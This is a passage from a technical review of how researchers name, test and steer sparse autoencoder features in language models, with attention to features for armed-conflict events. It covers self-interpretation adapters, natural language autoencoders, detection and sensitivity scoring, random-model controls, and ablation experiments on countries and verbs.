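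Grindrod accepts that the analogy is limited. Strips of paper have no interpretation, whereas many features respond to texts that share a meaning, which is some evidence that the features capture parts of that meaning. Grindrod's second argument is therefore that the features are too specific to be basic building blocks. A random sample of 25 from Gemma 2 2B includes features for roofing materials, air conditioning, video compression standards and "military campaigns and territorial control". Feature splitting makes the features of larger SAEs even more specific.

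Grindrod concludes that features are more like words than like parts of words. He favours a holistic view of meaning, in which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, and the same would apply to features. A list of labels omits these relations. For example, the label "ceasefires" does not show whether the feature is close to one for negotiations, one for fighting or one for legal agreements, and each would suggest a different concept. The nearest neighbouring features are therefore useful evidence for naming a feature, alongside the passages that activate it.

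### Adapters that let a model describe its own features

Another approach needs no example passages. Researchers insert a feature's direction into a language model in place of a word, then ask the model what the word means. Without training, the answers are unreliable because they depend on the direction's scale and are fluent even when wrong.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, improve this with an adapter, a small function that converts the direction into a form the model can read. The simplest useful version is

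*f*(*h*) = *αh* + *b*

where *h* is the feature's direction, *α* is a single number and *b* is a vector of the same length as *h*. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes only 4,097 numbers to learn. Training uses thousands of features with existing labels and adjusts *α* and *b* until the model tends to produce those labels. The language model itself does not change.

One example shows how much the adapter can help. A feature for code that handles programming events, such as mouse clicks, had the uninformative label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". Without an adapter, the model described the feature as a small hill at one scale and "a formal meeting or gathering" at another. Someone searching for event types could have wrongly concluded from the second description that the feature represented one. With the adapter, the model's descriptions were accurate at all three scales shown. Pepper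 and colleagues acknowledge picking this example because it was striking.

The main comparison used features from the same Llama 3.3 70B SAE as the "war and conflict" feature. A language model wrote new texts to fit each description, and Pepper and colleagues counted how many activated the feature. In a second test, a language model used the description to pick out texts that activate the feature, and its choices were scored by F1.

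| Source of the description | New texts that activated the feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Simplest adapter | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Original label | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| No adapter | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The adapters outperformed the labels they were trained on, probably because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Part of their advantage comes from having several descriptions to choose from, since simply paraphrasing the original labels raised their score from 50 to 60 percent. The ICLR 2026 abstract of the same project, *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations* by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, gives a smaller lead of 71 to 63 percent.

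The constant *b*, which does not depend on the feature, accounts for about 85 percent of the improvement in training. If the adapter receives a vector of zeros, the model still produces a generic description in the style of the training labels. A plausible label such as "references to military conflict" could therefore come partly from what labels usually look like.

Adapters also worked well on topics. Pepper and colleagues took activations from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the title of a Wikipedia article. With an adapter trained on other titles, the closest match was the correct title 94 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent without an adapter. But the same adapter did worse than no adapter on SAE features, so an adapter that works on topics may not work on other kinds of concepts.

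Pepper and colleagues' most relevant experiment for events tested whether descriptions of Llama's internal representations name something that the text only implies. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. For 500 such questions, they asked for descriptions of the representations at every token and layer. With an adapter, at least one description named the missing person or thing for 91 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent without one.

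Passage C poses a similar problem, because its missing bridge and fleeing families imply an attack that the text never mentions. But even on questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4 percent of the adapter's descriptions contained the right answer, and Pepper and colleagues knew which name to search for. A researcher who searched thousands of descriptions of passage C for "attack" might find it by chance, so they would need to run the same search on a similar sentence about a flood for comparison.

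### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and translates whole activations into short passages of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone.

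The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. They first train on summaries that Claude writes of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use those explanations better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions explain. This share was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

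An NLA can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

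Explanations also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study, cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about entities and 24 percent of claims about other details. Claims that recur on several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

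Good reconstruction does not prevent these errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude's initial summaries were deliberately false. The resulting NLA explained 68 percent of the variation in activations, compared with 70 percent for a normal one, but less than 1 percent of its claims about the text were true. Even in the normal NLA, reinforcement learning reduced the share of true claims from 21 to 7.6 percent. One likely reason is that explanations usually quote the last token correctly, which provides most of the useful information. Opus 4.6's explanations were far more accurate, so the small model's exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

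Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading explanations for their themes and checking important findings by other methods. It also describes the method as compute-intensive, since each activation requires hundreds of tokens of explanation. Explaining the 17 words of passage A would take about 5,000 tokens at 300 tokens per activation. Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them, but considers that they require too much compute for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

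The most reliable parts of an NLA's explanation may be the least useful for identifying events. An NLA explaining "truce" in passage A could correctly identify the theme as war and diplomacy, quote the last word, and still invent a broken ceasefire in Oslo. A reader could catch that mistake by checking the passage. But if an explanation of passage C mentioned an attack, a reader could not tell from the passage whether the model had inferred the attack or the verbalizer had made it up.

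## Testing a name on new text and by changing activations

A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly is a guess about how the feature behaves on all other text. If the label is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict where the feature activates in new passages. Published labels usually do well on such predictions, but the standard test sets suit common categories better than rare ones like event types. Even perfect predictions would not show whether the model uses the feature, so researchers also switch features off or turn them up and observe how the output changes. The most detailed study of this kind covers countries and words, not events.

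### Detection and fuzzing

In detection scoring, a language model reads a feature's label and a set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They picked 200 features at random from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each one from up to 15 of its strongest passages. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then judged 100 passages per feature. Half activated the feature, at varying strengths, and half were random passages that did not. The average score was 0.90, where guessing would give 0.50.

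Detection is easier than simulation, an older test in which the judge predicts the strength of the response on every token. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of GPT-4's labels for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8 in simulation. They also warn that a high score may reflect the judge's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label.

A judge can do well on detection by recognising the topic. Passages containing "shelling" are mostly war reports, so a judge given the label "armed attack" can succeed by separating war reports from unrelated text such as recipes. A token-level variant called fuzzing makes this harder. The judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. In passage A, in which envoys meet in Geneva after days of shelling, the judge should accept a mark on "shelling" and reject one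 on "Geneva". Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used fuzzing on SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores rose with model size, including in untrained models, a result discussed below.

### Rare events in a balanced test

Suppose a feature labelled "armed conflict" has been tested on 10,000 sentences from ordinary text, and people have coded every sentence.

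| | Reports armed conflict | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activates | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Feature does not activate | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The feature is useful but has obvious faults. It activates on 150 sentences, 120 of which fit the label, so its precision is 80 percent. There are 200 sentences about conflict in total, so its recall is 60 percent.

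Now suppose a researcher tests the feature on 200 sentences about conflict and 200 others. It still activates on 120 of the conflict sentences. It activates wrongly on 0.3 percent of other sentences, or an average of 0.6 out of 200. Precision is therefore 120 out of 120.6, or 99.5 percent. The feature is the same, but the researcher has removed 98 percent of the text on which it could activate wrongly. The test has a 54 percent chance of containing no false alarms.

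Detection scoring balances the test set differently, by whether the feature activates, and this hides the other fault. A test set might have 50 sentences that activate the feature and 50 that do not. About 40 of the first 50 would report conflict. The expected number among the other 50 is only 0.4, because the 80 conflict sentences that the feature missed are scattered among the 9,850 sentences that do not activate it. With a perfect judge, the detection score would be about 90 percent, the same as the average that Korznikov and colleagues found.

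| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 sentences | 80% | 60% |
| Half about conflict, half not | 99.5% | 60% |
| Half activating, half not | 80% | 99% |

A detection score barely changes even if the feature misses nearly all the sentences it should activate on. If the feature activated on only 15 sentences, 12 of them about conflict, its recall would be 6 percent, but the detection score would fall only from 89.6 to 89.1 percent.

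The effect grows as the event type becomes rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 sentences reported the event, as might be true of coups, a feature with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 28 percent, but its precision on a half-and-half test would still be 99.5 percent.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring labels for this kind of problem. They made a correct label too narrow by removing half of the examples it covers, or too broad by adding as many wrong examples as right ones. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Plain accuracy often did not, because most text neither fits the label nor activates the unit. In the example above, a feature that never activated would agree with the label on 98 percent of sentences. Precision alone and recall alone also failed the test.

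Five measures passed, including the F1 score and the correlation between the label and the strength of the response. But correlation passed only on a random sample of text. When half of the sample came from the strongest responses, as in much published work, correlation often failed to detect that a label was too broad.

### Writing new text to fit the label

Detection scoring uses existing text to find mistakes. In a sensitivity test, a language model writes new passages that should activate the feature, and the score is the share that do. *SAEExplainer* (2026) contains a typical prompt for writing these passages from a label. The prompt requires varied sentences of 15 to 30 words, each of which must unambiguously match the description. For an event label, requiring an unambiguous match probably encourages sentences full of words like "troops" and "war", so a feature that responds only to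 those words would also pass the test.

Labels do worse on this test than on detection. In the adapter experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, only 50 percent of the texts written from the original labels activated the feature. A low score may occur either because the label is wrong or because the feature responds to only some of the text it ought to cover.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features on new text written without reference to their labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten more like them. Adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such labels are often too general. On an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, most of the features they tested did well. But of 1,347 features with detection scores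 of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer.

Bad writing did not cause the failures. People compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They judged 79 percent of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature. Absorption, where a narrower feature takes over some of a broader one's cases, would produce this pattern.

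Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, while Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that detection scores generally rose with size. Someone choosing an SAE by its detection scores would therefore tend to pick one whose features more often fail to activate on relevant text.

The figures may not carry over to event features, because Tian, Tian and Hu had to leave out many features, and the best candidates for event concepts could well be among them. They kept 2,061 of the original 10,000. A feature had to activate at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, which removes features for rare events. It also had to keep activating when they cut each passage to ten tokens on either side, which removes features that need a whole sentence or more of context.

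Detection and sensitivity tests miss opposite kinds of error. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sentences are about armed conflict, that 50 of those 200 report artillery attacks, and that a feature activates on exactly those 50. The table compares three labels for this feature, assuming a perfect judge and new text that covers each label's cases in their usual proportions.

| Label | Detection score | Written text that activates it | F1 on all 10,000 |
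|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery attacks | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Armed conflict (too broad) | 99% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Artillery attacks on bridges, 10 sentences (too narrow) | 60% | 100% | 0.33 |

Detection scores barely show that "armed conflict" is too broad, and the text the model writes after its activations are changed doesn't show that "attacks on bridges" is too narrow. Running both tests would catch both mistakes. F1 can catch them in one step, but only if someone has coded text in which the event is as rare as it usually is.

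### A check for an event label

An event label needs a reference standard that does not depend on the feature or on a language model's judgement. *CEHA* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides one for the Horn of Africa. Experts on the region read 500 English descriptions, half from ACLED and half from GDELT, a much larger, automatically coded database. They decided whether each description reported a specific violent event directed at people and, if so, what type of conflict it was.

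The experts did not always agree. Agreement is usually measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a first trial, kappa for whether a description was relevant was 0.31. After Bai and colleagues clarified the definitions and added examples, it rose to 0.63, and kappa for the type of conflict was 0.72. If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.63 corresponds to about 82 percent agreement. These figures come from 20 descriptions and leave out an annotator who often disagreed with the others. Even so, a feature that matches one expert 80 percent of the time may do about as well as another expert would.

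CEHA is suitable for testing recall, because its 310 relevant descriptions are enough to estimate a recall of 60 percent to within five or six percentage points. It is unsuitable for testing precision, because 62 percent of its descriptions are relevant, far more than in ordinary news. To estimate precision, a researcher can run the feature over unfiltered text and have people code a random sample of the passages that activate it. CEHA's conflict types are also of limited use, because they record causes and victims: ethnic conflict, religious conflict, violence against women and climate-related conflict. An ambush could fall under any of them. *Abstractive Event Analysis of Armed Conflicts* (Simon, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UCDP-AEC, another dataset of armed-conflict events that might serve the same purpose.

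Ordinary reports can't separate the event from its vocabulary, so the check also needs contrast sets, which are small groups of texts written to pull the two apart. Passage B, about a woman's battle with cancer, has the words of conflict without the event. Passage C, about a missing bridge and fleeing families, may have the event without the words. These invented sentences extend them:

| Text | Reports armed conflict? | A feature for war words would |
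|---|---|---|
| Passage B | No | activate |
| The two bakeries called a truce in their price war. | No | activate |
| The army denied that it had shelled the port. | Only as a claim it rejects | activate |
| Men in uniform went from door to door, and by evening nobody on the street was alive. | Yes | stay off |
| Passage C after a report of artillery fire | By inference | stay off |
| Passage C after a report of heavy rain | No | stay off |

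The researcher should decide the entries in the middle column before looking at the feature, ideally with several coders. The two versions of passage C serve as the earlier test for features that merely stay active from preceding sentences, so the artillery version also needs a later sentence that gives the river as the cause.

Testing on translations shows whether the feature depends on English words. Some features work across languages, including the Gemma feature that promotes "war" in four of them. Testing on other genres is as important, because war memoirs and novels describe attacks without the standard phrases of news agencies, while sports reports and medical writing use those phrases for other subjects. Researchers should report precision and recall separately for each genre and language, since a feature that works only on news can still score well on average.

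The last part is a keyword baseline. A researcher writes a list of words such as "shelled", "troops" and "airstrike", tunes it on separate text, and runs it on the same test. Suppose the list flags 300 of the 10,000 sentences, and 150 of those 300 report conflict. It then has 50 percent precision, 75 percent recall and an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the feature. That lead is small enough that the feature might just be a better list of words. A clear lead on the contrast sets would be much stronger evidence that it is more than that. Keywords are a realistic baseline because GDELT's coding relies on them, though Bai and colleagues consider that coding less reliable than ACLED's and found many irrelevant articles in GDELT.

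Parts of this check already exist for events. CEHA provides events coded by people. The phrases that Muki and Owolabi inserted, such as "unprovoked", work like a contrast set, but the study tested the labels that models produce, not features inside the models. The test of neural chunks on food stories included control stories with a different structure. None of these three studies measured the precision and recall of a named SAE feature.

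### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

A label can pass tests on new text because of patterns in the text, even if the model has learned nothing. To find out how often this happens, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They used one model as it was before training, and in others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one of these, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output). As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input every time.

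Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. Only the noise control scored at about chance. Features from the random models often scored nearly as well as those from the trained models, especially in the larger models.

The likely reason is that a random network still receives the same vector every time "ceasefire" appears, and passes on a scrambled but consistent version of it. An SAE can learn a feature for that version, and a judge can easily apply the label "the word ceasefire". Heap and colleagues looked for such features by measuring the entropy of each feature's strongest responses across different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones.

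Entropy therefore works as a first filter for event features, and it takes little compute. An untrained model could have a ceasefire feature that responds to one word, but training would be a much likelier explanation for a feature that covers "shelled", "stormed" and "opened fire". The exception may be the untrained version with trained embeddings, where words with similar meanings may already be close together.

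Heap and colleagues argue that average label scores cannot show that SAEs find something of value in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing. The replies mostly accept the result but limit its scope. According to a post in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and other researchers considered the result valid but partly a product of the labelling procedure. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, though they point out that board games differ greatly from language. Reconstruction does not reliably distinguish trained models from random ones either. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that SAEs explained about the same share of the variation in Pythia-70M before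 and after training.

Korznikov and colleagues tried a related control that used a trained language model but kept part of the SAE random. The best version required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its average detection score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

This version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in another direction set by training. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. The encoder was also free to learn, and when it was fixed at random instead, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. The control shows that detection scores are an imprecise measure, but it doesn't show that random features are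 as good as learned ones.

Their test on artificial data is more worrying for event types. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were common. If real SAEs behave similarly, they could explain much of the variation in activations from news text and still have no feature for a rare event type such as coups.

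### Switching a feature off or turning it up

A feature that passes every test on text might still go unused by the model, since it could be a by-product of other computations. Ronge and colleagues therefore say that a part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the concept appears in the input and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output.

To change a feature, researchers edit the activation while the model is running. If the feature has strength *z* and direction *d*, setting its strength to *s* gives

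*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − *z*)*d*

Ablation sets *s* to zero, and amplification sets it to a high value. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) was 2 parts conflict, with direction (1, 0), and 1 part talks, with direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablating conflict leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is 1 part talks. A cruder method removes everything along the conflict direction and leaves (0, 0.8). That is 1 part talks and −0.6 parts conflict, so this method removes too much conflict. With thousands of overlapping features, removing too much of one can look like an effect of another.

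Researchers often measure the effect of an edit with KL divergence, which compares the model's next-word probabilities before and after. Suppose the model gives "truce" a 60 percent chance after "agreed to a", and ablating a negotiation feature lowers this to 10 percent. If the other words keep their relative shares, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. This is a large change, but KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change makes sense, so someone also has to look at which words became more likely.

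In an Anthropic experiment that Ronge and colleagues describe, researchers set the activation of a transit infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. Its answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge. The change fits the feature's label, but one striking example is weak evidence of how reliable such edits are.

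### Countries, translations and verbs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested such edits systematically. They studied questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". Instead of editing single features, they looked for groups of features that work together across the layers of Gemma 2 2B:

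1. They ran a prompt through the model with an SAE at every layer and kept the five strongest features on each token.
2. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths rose and fell together over the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. They dropped features that are active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text.
4. They treated each connected group that remained as one component, ablated it, and measured how much the prediction changed.

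For most questions, only two or three components had a large effect. Asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. With the China component ablated, its top answers were Madrid (39 percent), Warsaw and Rome, so it still answered with capitals, but not China's. With the capital-city component ablated, the most likely words included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

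Deng and colleagues then ablated the China component, amplified the Nigeria component and checked whether the model answered "Abuja". The questions in this test were worded differently from the ones used to find the components. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the edit should produce.

| Edit | Country facts | Translating words | Changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept, same relation | 96% | 75% | 48% |
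| Same concept, new relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| New concept and new relation | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The strongest country result is in the last row, where swapping both components made the model answer a question about China's currency with "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria. Ablating the components for country facts had small side effects, leaving accuracy at 100 percent on verbs and 93 percent on translation.

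The results were much worse for verbs. When the edit changed only the relation, the success rate for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense was 0 percent. Changing the verb as well raised it to 2 percent for synonyms. Ablating the verb components also lowered accuracy on country facts to 73 percent. When Deng and colleagues steered from "break" and "hide" to the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the component may represent words beginning with "s".

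The features' labels were a poor guide to what the components did. None of the components from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose Neuronpedia description mentioned Spain, so searching the descriptions for "Spain" would have missed the features that mattered. Some components for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland. Deng and colleagues instead chose components partly by ablating them and looking at the answers, which required some judgement and may have raised the success rates.

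Editing groups of features also worked better than editing single ones. Editing only the most influential feature for each country or relation lowered the three success rates for country facts from 96, 93 and 90 percent to 83, 83 and 75 percent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that combining similar features improves steering. An event type might also be spread over several features, so a weak effect from a single "armed conflict" feature would not prove that the model lacks the concept.

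Event types are probably harder to test than countries. Each country prompt named the country, so the China component could depend largely on the word "China", but Passage C names no event. The country questions also had one short correct answer each, while a report of an attack can continue in hundreds of reasonable ways. The verb task is less relevant to events than it sounds because it asked for word forms rather than what happened.

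### Whether a feature that detects a concept also steers it

A feature that responds to a concept in the input does not necessarily make the model produce that concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature in SAEs for the Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score is high if the feature activates on the same words that it promotes, and the output score is high if turning the feature up makes the model produce those words. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

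Steering results are weak evidence for or against a label, as the GPT-2 features for ceasefires show. The layer 3 feature promotes "ceasefire" and "truce" and probably responds to those words as well, so it might detect ceasefires but do little when amplified. The layer 11 feature may only track when a word like "treaty" is likely to come next, yet amplifying it could be very effective at making GPT-2 write about treaties.

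*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly argues that a label drawn from a feature's strongest passages may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes. It proposes testing features over a range of strengths, alone and in combination, and comparing the results with random directions of matching size. Testing at a single strength can miss a sudden change in behaviour at a higher one, and a feature may seem to do nothing alone because other features compensate for it. Ronge and colleagues also found that steering was fragile in Llama 3.1 8B, and that its results depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

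Even precise edits need to be compared with edits that use random features. Korznikov and colleagues used a test called RAVEL, which measures whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 in most settings. SAEs with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and those with directions kept close to random reached 0.78. The test trains a selector to choose which of about 74,000 features to swap, and with that many available, even random features can combine to produce roughly the right change.

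Deng and colleagues did not test event features, and neither did other experiments on whether models use the extracted concepts. The activation patching in Concept Component Analysis replaced whole activations, and the chunks that researchers grafted into prompts stood for foods, not for the sequence of events in a story.

A test for events could follow the same pattern as the one for countries, with passage A as the prompt. If a group of features represents armed attack, ablating it should change the model's answers about who fired and who was hurt, but not its answer about where the envoys met. Amplifying it after a neutral sentence, such as "The convoy reached the town at noon", should make the model describe an attack in varied words and include consequences such as casualties and blocked roads. If the model only repeated "war", that would be evidence only that the features promote a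 word. People who did not know which edit produced which text would have to code the results, including texts produced for comparison by editing random directions and a feature for bad news in general.

Passage C allows a sharper test. After a report of artillery fire, the model could complete "The bridge had been destroyed by" with "shells" or "floodwater". Ablating the attack features while the model reads the report should shift probability towards "floodwater", whereas ablating illness features or a random group of features of the same size should not.
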